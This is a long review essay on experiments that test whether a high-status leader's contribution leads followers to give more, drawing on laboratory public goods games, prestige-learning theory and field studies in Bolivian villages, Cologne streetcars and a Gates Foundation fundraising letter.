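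Kumru and Vesterlund compared their results with those in *Leading-by-example and signaling in voluntary contribution games* (Potters, Sefton and Vesterlund, 2007), which used nearly the same game without creating any status. In that experiment, leaders contributed 27% of the time and followers matched 33% of contributions.

| | Leaders who contributed | Followers who matched a contribution |
|---|---|---|
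| High-status leader, low-status follower | 55% | 45% |
| No status | 27% | 33% |
| Low-status leader, high-status follower | 33% | 30% |

Pairs with a low-status leader behaved much like pairs without any status, so followers did not seem to avoid low-status leaders. The difference came from pairs in which the leader had a star and the follower did not, where contributions rose. The comparison therefore cannot separate the effect of the leader's star from the effect of the follower's lack of one. It is also between two separate experiments, so small differences in procedure or participants could matter.

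### The best or the worst scorer in the centre

Eckel, Fatas and Wilson (2010), in *Cooperation and status in organizations*, studied larger groups that stayed together. They recruited 80 participants at the University of Valencia and formed groups of four with one central player, whose contributions the other three could see. In half the groups the central player had scored best on a trivia quiz, and in the other half worst. Everyone knew how the central player had got the position.

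In each round, every player received 50 units and chose how many to contribute. The researchers doubled the contributions and divided them equally among the four players, so each player got back 0.5 units for every unit contributed. According to *Low-status leaders are ignored* (2010), a press release from Rice University, followers saw the leader's contribution and their own earnings at the end of each round. The leader's example could therefore influence followers only from the next round on, so she was not strictly a first mover.

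Over the first 20 rounds, average contributions were between 40% and 50% of the units under both kinds of leader, but followers imitated high-status leaders more closely. High-status leaders kept their contributions fairly steady, and their followers' contributions were steadier too. Low-status leaders gave more as the game went on, but their followers gave less in the later rounds.

On average, status appeared to make no difference. In Pittsburgh, however, high-status leaders gave more and followers responded more strongly to them. In Valencia, low-status leaders raised their contributions while high-status leaders did not, which may have hidden the effect of followers' stronger response to high-status leaders. The low-status leaders may have given more because their followers were giving less and they wanted to get the group to give more.

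Rick Wilson, one of the researchers, advised high-status leaders to risk making high contributions, saying that followers would do the same. The experiment doesn't really test this advice, because the high-status leaders mostly stayed at their starting level. With a return of 0.5, a leader would gain from contributing an extra unit only if her three followers together added more than one unit in response, which closer imitation makes more likely but does not guarantee.

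The followers could also respond to one another. A follower could use her own contribution and earnings to calculate the group's total, then subtract her own and the leader's contributions to find how much the other two followers had given together. If one follower ignored a low-status leader, the others could notice the lower total and give less themselves. Part of the decline may have come from these reactions rather than from each follower's own view of the leader.

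Unlike the stars in Pittsburgh, these leaders really were the best or the worst at the quiz, and good quiz players may differ from poor ones in other ways that affect how they play. The comparison also doesn't show whether followers were attracted by the best scorer or put off by the worst. Followers may have objected more to the odd practice of choosing a leader because she came last than to the leader herself. In a University of Texas at Dallas release, *Leadership success linked to social status* (Martinez, 2011), Catherine Eckel, another of the researchers, similarly said that leaders cannot be chosen arbitrarily or by a process that people see as unfair.

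### What punishment changed

In rounds 21 to 40, leaders could pay to reduce followers' earnings, and followers could do the same to leaders. Contributions then rose substantially in groups with a low-status leader but only slightly in groups with a high-status leader.

The low-status leaders achieved this increase by threatening their followers' earnings. They punished more, and their followers retaliated. Between the cost of punishing and the cost of being punished, they earned considerably less than any other players in the experiment.

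Wilson proposed that high-status leaders do not need to punish because people follow them anyway. That fits the finding that followers imitated high-status leaders more closely, but groups with these leaders had contributed less than half of their units, so contributions could have risen much further. A simpler explanation may be that high-status leaders punished less often, so their punishment was unlikely to have much effect. Because status affected both how often leaders punished and how followers reacted, the results do not show what would have happened if both kinds of leader had punished equally.

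A central position may help a leader even without higher rank. In *Social Hierarchies*, Fatas, Meléndez-Jiménez and Solaz placed players in different networks and let them observe and punish only their neighbours. Groups with one central player whom everyone observed contributed about as much as groups in which everyone could see everyone, while groups in other incomplete networks contributed less. A leader's visibility can therefore matter as well as her status, and the comparison in Valencia held visibility constant.

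### Do high-status people go first?

Leaders in these two experiments had no choice about leading. Outside the laboratory, somebody usually has to decide to go first, and status may influence who does. Simpson, Willer and Ridgeway (2012), in *Status Hierarchies and the Organization of Collective Action*, predicted that high-status people would take more initiative and contribute more overall, and that low-status people would be more eager to match high-status people than the reverse. They reviewed existing evidence on the last two predictions and tested the first in a preliminary experiment that used students' academic experience as the marker of status. The results supported the prediction.

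*Status Characteristics and the Provision of Public Goods* (Tutić and Grehl, 2018) reports a larger test with 176 students. Each group of four had two stars and two non-stars. A clock counted down from 60 seconds, and every player lost a cent per second until two of them had volunteered. Volunteering cost 40 cents. If fewer than two had volunteered when time ran out, everyone lost another 40 cents. Each player therefore wanted the clock to stop quickly but preferred that two others pay the 40 cents.

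The students played 15 rounds, in new groups each time. Stars received more comfortable places, free soft drinks and chocolate, while non-stars got nothing. The sessions differed in how students became stars:

- In the random sessions (60 students), they drew envelopes and knew that the result was pure chance.
- In the quiz sessions (60 students), the researchers told them that the stars had done better on a test of analytic skills, though the scores were in fact random.
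- In the self-rating sessions (56 students), the stars were those who had placed themselves higher on a ten-step ladder of student status, based on such things as grades, career prospects and friends.

Stars volunteered significantly more often than non-stars in the quiz sessions (p = 0.018) and in the self-rating sessions (p = 0.002), but not in the random sessions (p = 0.54). In the quiz and self-rating sessions combined, a star's odds of volunteering were 1.67 times those of a non-star. For a typical student, this means volunteering in roughly 43% of rounds instead of 31%. Stars also volunteered about five seconds sooner.

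These rates partly depend on speed. The round ended when the second player volunteered, so a non-star who was willing to pay but waited a little longer counted as not contributing. Some of the stars' higher rate may come from volunteering sooner, which would exaggerate the difference between stars and non-stars in willingness to pay. Volunteering early is still a kind of leadership, since it saves the others money.

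Groups did somewhat better when rank seemed meaningful. Students lost 68 cents less per session in the quiz and self-rating sessions than in the random ones. That is around a tenth of their average loss, which was about €7 of the €26 they started with. Groups also found two volunteers more often, although that difference was less certain (p = 0.088).

Players could not see during a round whether anyone else had volunteered, so the experiment does not test whether people follow high-status leaders, as Tutić and Grehl point out. It does help explain the leaders' behaviour in Pittsburgh, because high-status people contributed more even when nobody could see and copy them during the round.

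### Does the rank have to be earned?

Stars in the random sessions got the same chocolate and better seats but volunteered no more than anyone else, so good treatment alone did not make people generous. Tutić and Grehl argue that status works through expectations, because people expect more of a player who did well on the quiz but have no reason to expect more of one who drew a lucky envelope.

The contrast is less clear than it looks from the separate p-values. Stars in the quiz and self-rating sessions volunteered significantly more than stars in the random sessions, but a more direct test is whether the gap between stars and non-stars differed between the two kinds of session. A rough calculation from the published estimates gives a p-value of about 0.12 for that difference, so the random sessions don't rule out an effect of unearned rank.

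Other experiments also disagree about whether status has more effect when people earn it on a test. Ball and colleagues used a similar star ceremony in an earlier experiment on buying and selling. They found that status had a smaller effect when it was earned on a test than when it was obviously random, and suspected that participants thought the test unfair. Kumru and Vesterlund therefore replaced its obscure economics questions with general knowledge. Whether people accept the ranking as fair may matter more than whether a test produced it.

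### When rank lowers cooperation

In *Hierarchy is Detrimental for Human Cooperation* (Cronin, Acheson and colleagues, 2015), rank had the opposite effect. The researchers ranked participants in groups of ten, some by their performance on computer tasks and others at random, and then paired them. Each player had 20 units, and both contributed to a pot at the same time. If the pot reached 20 units, it doubled to 40; otherwise, both players lost what they had put in.

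Pairs reached the target less often when the players were ranked, and it made no difference whether they had earned their ranks. This was mainly because lower-ranked players contributed less, and their contributions fell further as the game went on. Higher-ranked players gave more over time, apparently to make up for this, but often not enough.

The reason was probably how the money was divided. The higher-ranked player proposed a split of the 40 units. If the partner refused, a lottery gave the whole pot to one of them, with better odds for the higher-ranked player. Low-ranked players therefore had good reason to expect a small share, and they gave more when their partner's rank was closer to their own. Because rank meant power over the proceeds, it was closer to dominance, which rests on force or threat, than to prestige. The players also moved simultaneously, so they could not follow a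 leader's example. The experiment does not contradict the results from Pittsburgh and Valencia, where everyone received the same return from the pool, but it suggests that those results might not hold if leaders could take a larger share.

Experiments that compare how much high- and low-ranking people give have had mixed results. Gong and Sanfey (2017), in *Social rank and social cooperation*, ranked people on a reaction-time task and found that those at the top tended to cooperate more than those at the bottom. *The effects of social vs. asocial threats on group cooperation* found that high- and low-ranking participants contributed similar percentages of their money, and it cites earlier findings that high-ranking people give more and that they give less. These results make it doubtful that high rank reliably makes people more generous, but none of the comparisons measures how followers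 respond.

How people gain their rank may explain some of the disagreement. In *Collaborative hierarchy maintains cooperation in asymmetric games*, participants played a public goods game, and the researchers ranked them by either their group's earnings or their own. The participants then played a second game in which higher-ranked players stood to gain more. Cooperation fell when the ranks came from individual earnings, but not when they came from group earnings. A player can earn the most in a public goods game by keeping her tokens while others contribute, so a high individual rank may belong to someone who took advantage of her group. The researchers found that participants treated the rankings as a reputation, using them to judge who had cooperated before.

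## Why would status make people imitate?

Followers may copy a high-status leader because they enjoy giving alongside her, because they think she knows what to do, or because they believe that people of her rank should lead and others should follow. These explanations differ about where status should matter. A wish for association should work only when followers give to the same project as the leader. Copying a leader for her knowledge should fade as followers come to know the game themselves, and shared beliefs about who leads should matter most when everyone in the group knows the leader's rank. (Outside the laboratory, a famous donor's gift may also be a sign that a charity is good, but in these games followers already know what a contribution is worth.)

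### Giving alongside high-status people

Kumru and Vesterlund designed their experiment around the wish for association. In their model, players A and B each have one unit of money, which they either keep (g = 0) or give (g = 1). Player i's satisfaction, where j is the other player, is

U_i = 1 − g_i + m(g_A + g_B) + e_i(s_j − s_i)g_A g_B

All the terms but the last are the usual payoff of the public goods game. In the last term, s_i and s_j are the players' status scores, and e_i, between 0 and 1, is how much player i cares about status. The product g_A g_B equals 1 only if both players give, so the association affects them only when they support the same project. Players like giving alongside someone of higher status and dislike giving alongside someone of lower status.

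Suppose A leads, her status exceeds B's by d, and e = 1 for both players. We start with B's choice and work backwards.

- If A has given, B gets 2m + d from giving and 1 + m from keeping, so he gives if d is above 1 − m.
- If A expects B to copy her, she gets 2m − d from giving and 1 from keeping, so she gives if d is below 2m − 1.

Both players therefore give when the gap d is between 1 − m and 2m − 1. At m = 0.75, the return in the Pittsburgh experiment, that range is 0.25 to 0.5. With a smaller gap, B values giving alongside A too little to make up for the quarter of a unit that giving costs, and with a larger one, A dislikes giving alongside B too much to give. Both players can give only if m is above 2/3. At m = 0.6, B gives only if the gap is more than 0.4, but A gives only if it is less than 0.2.

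If B leads instead, A never copies him, because giving would cost her money and associate her with someone of lower status. B foresees this and keeps his money. Both players also keep their money if they choose at the same time, so in this model a fundraiser succeeds only by asking the high-status person first and announcing her gift.

The upper limit on d comes entirely from the assumption that people dislike giving alongside people of lower status. Without that assumption, A gives whenever she expects B to copy her, however large the gap. The Pittsburgh results fit this version better, since followers there did not seem to avoid low-status leaders.

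The model also predicts that nobody gives when the low-status player leads, but a third of low-status leaders gave. It makes more sense as a description of one motive that adds to others, such as conditional cooperation. It is harder to explain what association could mean in this experiment, since partners were anonymous and changed every round, and no third person learned that a non-star had given alongside a star. The pleasure of association would have to be private, perhaps a habit from ordinary life, where being seen with high-status people can be useful.

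The trading experiment by Ball and colleagues offers some independent support. High-status traders got the larger share of the gains whether they were buying or selling, as if the other side would accept a worse price to deal with them. But the experiment deliberately used a market with many possible equilibrium prices. If both sides expected high-status traders to do better, that could have settled the price even if nobody enjoyed the association.

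### Copying people who seem to know more

*The evolution of prestige* (Henrich and Gil-White, 2001) starts from the fact that people learn many of their skills by copying others. Someone who copies the best hunter will usually do better than someone who copies a hunter at random. She also needs to spend time near him, so she offers him help and praise in return. A newcomer who can't yet judge hunting skill can see who the others defer to and copy that person. In ASU News' *From leadership to influencers* (2026), the researcher Robin Watson calls this a snowball effect, since each person who defers to someone makes others more likely to do the same.

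*The Big Man Mechanism* gives the example of a learner who watches a successful hunter leave early, eat carrots, say a prayer and add a third feather to his arrows. She cannot tell which of these habits help him hunt, so she copies most of them. The paper also describes research in Fijian villages, where people who saw someone as the best yam grower were about seven times as willing to learn from that person about yams, and two to three times as willing to learn from them about fishing and medicinal plants. Such broad copying would explain how winning a trivia quiz could affect charitable behaviour.

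*Prestige-biased social learning* (Jiménez and Mesoudi, 2019) reviews the evidence for the theory and finds it mixed. In an experiment by Atkisson and colleagues, participants who designed virtual arrowheads could see how long others had spent looking at each design, and they tended to copy the designs that had received the most attention. When they could also see each design's score, they still used attention about as much as scores, even though attention was unrelated to success. But in an experiment by Chudek and colleagues, children who watched adults open a puzzle box copied pointless actions as often from an adult whom others had ignored as from one whom others had watched closely.

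Kumru and Vesterlund give three reasons to doubt that followers in Pittsburgh copied stars because they thought the stars understood the game better. (Copying stars simply because one likes being associated with clever people counts as the association motive.)

The game was so simple that it is unlikely anyone took a good trivia score as a sign of insight into it. Participants had also worked out the possible payoffs beforehand and seen the answers on a blackboard. This is a good argument against the idea that followers gave to earn more money. A follower moves last and always earns more by keeping her dollar, so a star's understanding of the payoffs could not have given the follower a financial reason to give. She might still have been unsure what a decent person does in such a game, and learners who copy broadly would look to a star for that too.

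If followers were learning, the effect of status should have faded over the 12 rounds, and there are signs that it did. In the first six rounds, a star's contribution raised the follower's chance of giving by 21 percentage points more than a non-star's did. In the last six, the difference was 7 points. With only eight sessions, this drop could easily be chance, or the excitement of the award ceremony may have worn off.

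**Followers responded to a star's refusal to give much as they did to a non-star's.** If they thought the stars were wiser, they should have copied their refusals as well as their gifts. But people rarely give after anyone refuses, so even a follower who trusted stars completely could hardly have given less. A better test would be whether followers stop giving after a star keeps her money in a game where most followers give by default.

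**Low-status leaders lost little or no influence.** Followers copied the non-stars almost as often as followers copied leaders in the experiment without status. If they had thought the non-stars were less intelligent, they should have copied them less, though a comparison between two separate experiments cannot rule out a small loss of influence. Some evidence also suggests that rank changes how people learn, whatever they think of the person they are watching. In *Social Status and Social Learning*, Zakharov and Bondarenko had pairs guess a hidden fact repeatedly and found that people who felt high in status relied less on their partner's choices and more on their own information. The stars may have copied less for that reason.

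Kumru and Vesterlund's arguments make it unlikely that followers copied stars to make money, but followers may still have looked to stars for how to behave. Copying for knowledge should be more common when people are unsure of the best choice, as in the game Eckel and Wilson (2007) studied in *Social learning in coordination games*. Participants did best if they all chose a risky option, but the risk led most groups in such games to settle on a safer, less profitable one. Before choosing, everyone observed the moves of one player, who had either high or low status based on a trivia quiz. This player was another participant in some sessions and simulated in others. Groups reached the more profitable outcome more often when the observed player had high status.

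It is less clear whether players learned from the high-status player they imitated. Suppose the risky option pays 10 if your partner also chooses it and nothing otherwise, while the safe option always pays 6. The risky option pays more on average if the chance that your partner will choose it is above 60%. If you see a high-status player choose it, and know that your partner saw this too, your estimate of that chance might rise from 50% to 70% because you expect your partner to follow her, even if you think she knows no more than you do.

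### When everyone expects the leader to be followed

Sociologists explain how such beliefs arise with status characteristics theory, which Willer outlines in *A Status Theory of Collective Action*. The theory concerns groups working on a shared task. People in the same culture hold similar beliefs about characteristics such as gender, race and particular skills. Ridgeway and Markus (2022) describe these in *The Significance of Status* as beliefs about which types of people are more worthy and competent. Group members combine what they know about each person into a ranking they largely agree on. Those at the top get more chances to act, receive better evaluations and have more influence.

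The beliefs can organise a group even if they are wrong. Redhead and Power (2022), in *Social hierarchies and social networks in humans*, compare some status distinctions to the rule about which side of the road to drive on, which is arbitrary but works because everyone knows it. If everyone expects high-status people to go first and the rest to match them, as *Status Hierarchies and the Organization of Collective Action* predicted, nobody has to wonder who should start.

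The original theory covers only groups whose members all want the task to succeed. In a public goods game, members are also tempted to keep their money. Shared expectations could overcome that temptation through conditional cooperation, in which people give more when they expect others to give more. In Gächter and Renner's groups of four, each extra token from the leader raised what followers expected of one another by 0.37, which was too little for her to gain in the same round. If a high-status leader raised that expectation by 0.6 per token, and followers matched it as closely as they did in the experiment, each would give about 0.55 more. The three together would add 1.66 tokens, above the 1.5 that the leader needs to gain.

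In both cases, followers find that the others behave much as they expected. The belief that people follow a high-status leader is therefore nearly self-fulfilling, and so is the belief that they don't. A leader who understands this has good reason to give more when she has high status.

This cannot be the whole explanation for Pittsburgh, where each leader had only one follower. That follower had no one else's behaviour to predict, so expectations could have affected her only by making her feel that she ought to match a star. The explanation also predicts that status matters more in larger groups, but Pittsburgh and Valencia differed in too many ways for a comparison to test that.

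### Do leaders give because others expect it?

Expectations might also affect the leader directly, if she gives because she thinks people in her position should. Fernández-Duque and Hiscox (2022) tested this in *Altruistic or Expected Leadership?* with 394 leaders at Harvard and three private universities in Mexico City. Each leader divided money between herself and a Save the Children fund for East Africa. She chose one donation for a follower to see before making his own and another for him to see only afterwards. He would see her gift either way, so any difference between the two amounts should reflect the chance to influence him rather than a wish to look good.

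Most leaders (70%) gave the same amount whether or not they could influence the follower, while 22% gave more when they had influence and 8% gave less. Each leader then chose which of the two situations would be more likely to count. Among those who had given more when they had influence, 58% favoured the situation without it. They seem to have given the extra reluctantly, out of duty, and hoped to avoid paying it.

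A leader who cares only about the charity would also avoid going first if she expected the follower to give less after seeing her gift. Leaders who predicted this were more likely to avoid going first. Leaders also gave more extra money if they expected followers to respond strongly. But Fernández-Duque and Hiscox conclude that altruism explains leaders' behaviour better than expectations do.

Expectations still had some effect. Leaders gave more extra money if they thought other people expected a lot from leaders with influence. On average, they thought others would predict gifts of 57% of the money from leaders with influence and 37% from those without it. Leaders actually gave 60% and 56%, so influence made a much smaller difference than they thought others would expect. The leaders were anonymous and had no assigned rank, so the experiment shows what people expect of someone who goes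 first. Status might add to those expectations.

Followers' behaviour in the American sample is also informative. When another person was watching, followers gave 21 cents more for each extra dollar from the leader, but without an audience they did not respond to the leader at all. Some imitation may therefore depend on a third person being there to notice it. (In Mexico, where followers had no audience, 267 of the 317 gave everything they had, which left little room for a leader to influence them.)

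High rank may also make people feel responsible for others. In an experiment in *Social status and prosocial behavior* (Zheng, Schram and Song, 2023), one of two players proposed how much effort each should put into a joint project. The other then set the actual amounts, but paid a cost for departing from the proposal. High-status players were less selfish, and those who set the final amounts took on relatively more of the effort themselves. Zheng and colleagues attribute this to a sense of responsibility.

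The stars in Pittsburgh were not especially generous as followers, which seems to contradict this. But a follower there decided only about her own dollar, while the second player in the joint project decided how hard both people would work. People may feel responsible when they both have high rank and decide for others. Leading is closer to deciding for others than following is, so high-status leaders might give more even if they do not expect anyone to copy them.

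### Prestige, dominance and generous leaders

All these explanations concern followers who are free to ignore the leader. In *Dominance in Humans*, Zeng, Cheng and Henrich contrast prestige, which comes from competence or the ability to benefit others, with dominance, which comes from aggression, threats and intimidation. Cheng and colleagues (2013) found that people in laboratory groups gained influence in both ways, but that prestigious and dominant people differed in how they spoke, how they carried themselves and what they felt. In an earlier study of university sports teams, players' prestige was unrelated to their dominance. Prestigious players tended to be kind, and teammates sought their advice on many subjects.

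A dominant leader needs a way to hurt people who refuse to follow. Leading by example doesn't give her one, so dominance should help little in most of these games. The low-status leaders in Valencia, who raised contributions only once they could punish, were relying on something like dominance without prestige.

The distinction is central to *The Big Man Mechanism*, in which Henrich, Chudek and Boyd model how copying prestigious people could spread cooperation through a population over generations.

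1. Children learn either to cooperate or not to, mostly from adults who have done well.
2. As adults, they join randomly formed groups, each with one high-status leader, who acts first.
3. Each follower copies the leader with probability p and otherwise does what he learned as a child.
4. Followers keep the behaviour they copied, and the next generation learns from them.

People who cooperate ordinarily do worse than those who don't, because everyone shares the benefits but only cooperators contribute. Copying changes this by making members of the same group alike, so cooperators tend to be in groups with other cooperators and receive more from them. If each follower copies the leader with probability p, the chance that two followers have both copied her is p². In a large group, cooperation spreads if p² × b is greater than c, where b is the total benefit of a contribution to the group and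 c is what the contributor gives up. Followers must therefore copy the leader more than half the time if b is four times c, and more than about 71% of the time if b is only twice c.

This depends on followers keeping the behaviour they copied. If only a share s of them do, the condition becomes s × p² × b > c. When people go along with a leader only out of fear or politeness and return to their old behaviour afterwards, s is zero and cooperation cannot spread in large groups. That would explain why prestige could support cooperation when deference alone could not.

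The model also explains why prestigious people might become generous. A leader who contributes causes a share p of her followers to contribute too, and she receives part of the benefit. The calculation is the same as for a self-interested leader, with the follower response r equal to p times the number of followers. In large groups, natural selection favours more generous leaders if p × b is greater than c. This condition is easier to meet than the one for cooperation to spread, because p is larger than p². But a gene for generosity might also make followers more generous, and nobody copies them. Large groups have more followers for each leader, so the model predicts that prestigious people will be especially generous in groups of about five but not in groups of a hundred.

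Henrich, Chudek and Boyd assume in their model that people copy prestigious leaders, so the model is not evidence that they do. It predicts that followers should go on cooperating after the leader has gone, which mere deference would not predict. Other experiments have found that seeing someone behave generously can make people more generous for weeks. Neither the Pittsburgh nor the Valencia experiment tested whether followers keep doing what they copied from a high-status leader.

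### When generosity comes first

Outside the laboratory, leaders often have status because they have been generous. Willer argues that group members respect people who help the group by giving up a lot relative to what they have, because such sacrifices show that the givers care about the group. The respect then makes them care more about the group, so they give more.

In three of Willer's four 2009 experiments, people who contributed more to a group gained status and influence, and others cooperated with them more and gave them larger gifts. They gained status because others saw them as motivated to help the group. In the fourth, participants who learned that others respected them for their contributions gave more afterwards and thought better of the group. Price and Van Vugt (2014), in *The evolution of leader–follower reciprocity*, see leadership as an exchange in which leaders provide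 a service and followers give them prestige in return. Willer rejects the idea of a direct exchange because, in his theory, respect changes how much people value the group.

If generosity earns status, it is hard to tell from everyday life whether status makes people imitate. Followers may match a respected donor simply because she gives a lot, as conditional cooperators would with anyone, and the same gifts may have earned her that respect. The Pittsburgh experiment avoided this problem by awarding stars arbitrarily and changing partners every round, so leaders could not build a reputation. In the Valencia experiment, groups stayed together, so leaders could in principle have earned respect by giving. Low-status leaders gave more over time, yet their followers gave less, so generosity does not always make up for a low starting rank.

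### An experiment to separate the explanations

A better experiment would pair leaders and followers in all four combinations of high and low status. If non-stars copied everyone more than stars did, the follower's low rank would partly explain the Pittsburgh result. If followers cared only about the status gap, as in Kumru and Vesterlund's model, stars would copy other stars no more than non-stars copied other non-stars. Each follower would fill in a reply table, so that replies to the same gift could be compared, and would play only one round, so that leaders could not earn a reputation.

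The researchers could then change one feature at a time. The table shows how each change should affect the extra influence of high-status leaders if only one explanation were true.

| Change | Association | Knowledge | Shared expectations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followers see the leader give, but contribute to a separate pool | Disappears | Remains | Probably shrinks |
| Everyone knows that the stars won a lottery | Remains if people still admire them | Disappears | Remains if people still expect others to follow them |
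| Only one follower in the group learns the leader's rank | Remains for that follower | Remains for that follower | Shrinks |

Asking leaders how they expect followers to respond would show whether high-status leaders give more because they are more optimistic. Hiding leaders' gifts until the end could show whether rank makes them more generous even when they can't influence anyone. A final round without a leader would test whether followers keep up the behaviour they copied.

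Such an experiment would need many more followers than the 48 in the Pittsburgh experiment. If the difference in matching were as large as in Pittsburgh, researchers would need about 160 followers for each kind of leader to have an 80% chance of a statistically significant result. Showing that one of the changes in the table removes the difference would take about 300 followers in each of four conditions, or 1,200 in all.

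## Does the effect of status hold in villages, charities and workplaces?

In field experiments, leaders' status comes from ranks they already hold in everyday life instead of a ribbon or a quiz score, and followers are asked to give to a real cause. In villages, on public transport and in fundraising letters, people gave somewhat more readily when a high-status person gave first, although the evidence from villages is weak. But in workplaces, employees gave less after hearing about a superior's donation than after hearing about a coworker's.

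### Village presidents in Bolivia

*Leadership and the voluntary provision of public goods* (Jack and Recalde, 2015) reports research in 52 small rural communities in Bolivia. Each community elects a president, who requests money from the municipality, develops local projects, deals with outsiders and organises collective work. J-PAL, a research network on poverty, says in its summary, *Local Leadership and the Voluntary Provision of Public Goods in Bolivia*, that presidents do not actively seek the position and find that it takes a lot of time and effort.

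The researchers invited people from 12 households in each community to a meeting and split them into two groups of about five or six. Each participant received 10 bolivianos for attending and 35 for filling in a questionnaire, a total of about $6.50, or a day's farm wage. They could keep the 35 bolivianos, paid in five-boliviano coins, or give any part of it towards environmental education books for the local school, which received one book for every 10 bolivianos given. In some groups everyone gave privately. In others, either the president or a randomly chosen participant announced a gift first. The rest then gave privately behind a cardboard partition, so the president could not reward or punish individual followers.

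In all, 580 people took part in 104 groups. Their average gifts, in bolivianos, were:

| | Everyone gives privately | Random leader | President leads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader | – | 10.6 | 14.3 |
| Each follower | – | 7.4 | 7.8 |
| Everyone | 7.8 | 8.0 | 9.0 |

After adjusting for differences between communities and participants, Jack and Recalde estimated that a group gave 9.4 bolivianos more in total when the president led than when everyone gave privately. That is about a fifth more, or nearly enough for one extra book. The estimate is only marginally significant, with a standard error of 5.2. Groups with a randomly chosen leader gave no more than groups without a leader, and the difference between the two kinds of leader was significant (p = 0.04).

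Nearly all of the increase over private giving came from the presidents. By the unadjusted averages, a president gave 6.5 bolivianos more than a typical person who gave privately, while the four or five followers together added only about 0.3. Presidents gave 3.7 bolivianos more than random leaders, and their followers together gave about 2 more than the random leaders' followers. Leaders' own giving therefore made up around three-fifths of that difference, much as it did in Pittsburgh.

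Presidents do not seem to be unusually generous. The eight who were in groups where everyone gave privately gave about as much as their neighbours, though eight is a very small sample. Presidents may have given more when they led because they expected others to copy them, or because everyone in the room heard how much they gave. Jack and Recalde's design cannot separate these motives.

### A response in both directions

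Presidents could discourage giving as well as encourage it, so followers' average gift hardly changed. When people gave privately, 38% gave at least 10 bolivianos. That share rose by 15 percentage points when a president gave at least 10 and fell by 18 points when a president gave less. With randomly chosen leaders, it rose by 12 points and fell by 9, though the fall was not statistically significant.

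Giving a large gift instead of a small one therefore changed the share by 33 points when the gift came from a president and by 22 points when it came from a random leader. This 11-point gap is close to the 14-point gap between stars and non-stars in Pittsburgh. But the Bolivian gap could easily be due to chance (p = 0.53), so the experiment is only weak evidence that villagers respond more strongly to a gift from a president than to the same gift from a random leader.

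The response is even less certain when measured in money. Followers each gave an estimated 1.3 bolivianos more, or about 6 more per group, when a president gave at least 10 bolivianos than when a president gave less, but the standard error is as large as the estimate. When Jack and Recalde used the exact size of the leader's gift, they found no response to either kind of leader. One reason may be that a few presidents gave far more than their followers were willing to match. The largest gift was 40 bolivianos, more than followers had received for the questionnaire.

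A respected person who holds back can also do harm outside fundraising. Miller and Mobarak, cited by Jack and Recalde, found that people in Bangladesh were more likely to adopt a new technology when all the local opinion leaders accepted it, and less likely when all of them rejected it.

### What made the presidents influential?

Villagers may copy a president because she knows whether the books are worth buying. To test this, the researchers let half of the participants, always including the leader, look through the books for about five minutes before anyone gave. If so, followers who had seen the books should depend less on the leader's example.

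After a small gift from a president, followers who had not seen the books were much less likely to give at least 10 bolivianos, while those who had seen them were not significantly affected. After a large gift, both groups became more likely to give that much. Not having seen the books may therefore explain why a small gift put people off, but it does not seem to be the only reason a large one encouraged them.

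The experiment may understate the role of knowledge. A president might know things that nobody can learn from looking through a book, such as whether the teachers would use it. Also, the followers who had not seen the books did not know that the leader had seen them.

Besides holding office, presidents differ from their neighbours in gender, education, wealth, attendance at meetings, trust in non-governmental organisations and how likely they are to be teachers. Jack and Recalde combined these traits into a score of how closely each leader resembled a typical president. Followers' gifts were closer to a randomly chosen leader's gift when that leader had a high score. Randomly chosen leaders with high scores had about as much influence as the presidents they resembled.

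This suggests that presidents owe part of their influence to the qualities that helped get them elected. The evidence is limited because the study had only 36 random leaders and the researchers could not assign education or wealth at random. Their measure of influence was also indirect. Although they controlled for the size of the leader's gift, a follower's gift can be close to the leader's simply because similar people give similar amounts.

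Villagers are sometimes influenced more by their peers than by their elected leaders. In *Follow the leader*, Ambler, Godlonton and Recalde (2021) showed farmers in rural Malawi a choice about risk made by a random peer, their group's elected leader or a leader from outside the group. Peers had the most influence, followed by the elected leader and then the outside leader. Ambler and colleagues suggest that farmers learn from their peers' choices and share risks with them. This result does not contradict the one from Bolivia, because the farmers were choosing how much risk to take, not how much to contribute to a group.

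### A rich-looking donor on the train

In *A field experiment on the impact of a prior donor's social status*, Ebeling, Feldhaus and Fendrich (2017) followed a person asking passengers for money on streetcars in Cologne. On some trips, a member of the research team acted as the leader by giving first, dressed to look either rich or poor. The passengers knew nothing about him except how he looked. On other trips, the team did not intervene.

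The working paper *Follow the Leader or Follow Anyone* (Ebeling, Feldhaus and Fendrich, 2012) reports that a donation was 65% more likely on a train where a poor-looking person gave first than on one where the researchers did nothing. It was another 22% more likely if the first donor looked rich. These figures imply that a rich-looking first donor roughly doubled the chance of a donation. Nearly two-thirds of that increase came from having a first donor of any kind, and the rest from the donor's appearance.

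The first donor worked for the researchers, so a high-status leader could not raise donations by choosing to give more, as presidents and stars did. The passengers also had no reason to expect a favour from a stranger who had no authority over them. The experiment is therefore a fairly direct test of how people respond to status.

What the clothes conveyed is less clear. Passengers may have admired the rich-looking man, or they may have thought that someone so unlike the beggar would give only if the need was real. A gift from a poor-looking man might also have seemed a larger sacrifice, which should have made passengers more likely to follow his example. The published figures cover the chance of a donation, not the amount given.

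### A famous name on a fundraising letter

Karlan and List (2020), in *How Can Bill and Melinda Gates Increase Other People's Donations*, varied whether followers knew who the leader was. They worked with TechnoServe, a charity that helps farmers and small businesses in poor countries. The Bill and Melinda Gates Foundation had agreed to add $2 to every $1 that people donated. In December 2009, TechnoServe sent letters to 61,466 people who had given to other charities but never to TechnoServe. Half of the letters named the foundation as the source of the extra money, and the other half said it came from an anonymous donor.

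Within three months, 1.06% of the people whose letters named the foundation had donated, compared with 0.84% of the others. Letters naming the foundation raised 42% more on average (44 cents instead of 31), which comes to about $4,000 across all of them. The difference in the share of people giving persisted over about the next seven years. This may be partly because TechnoServe could keep writing to people who had donated once, but had only rented the other addresses.

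Karlan and List think the foundation's name worked mainly as a sign of quality. A foundation with a large staff can investigate a charity before supporting it, and small donors can rely on its judgement. Their evidence is that the name had about five times as much effect on people who had given to two poverty charities that the foundation also funds as on others. In a separate survey, 43% of people who gave to international poverty charities knew what causes the foundation supports, compared with 28% of those who did not. But people who know the foundation's work may also admire it more, so the same pattern could arise if they wanted to join a prestigious donor.

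A later survey experiment tested the explanation more directly. The researchers described TechnoServe to nearly 1,000 Americans and told some of them that the Gates Foundation was one of its largest donors. About 34% of those told about the foundation rated the charity as very good or excellent, compared with 27% of people who heard nothing about a large donor, but the average rating on a five-point scale hardly differed. Some participants also read that the foundation had researched TechnoServe before giving. The effect came mainly from people who had not read this, although reading it should have made the effect clearer if people value the foundation's name because they assume that it checks charities carefully.

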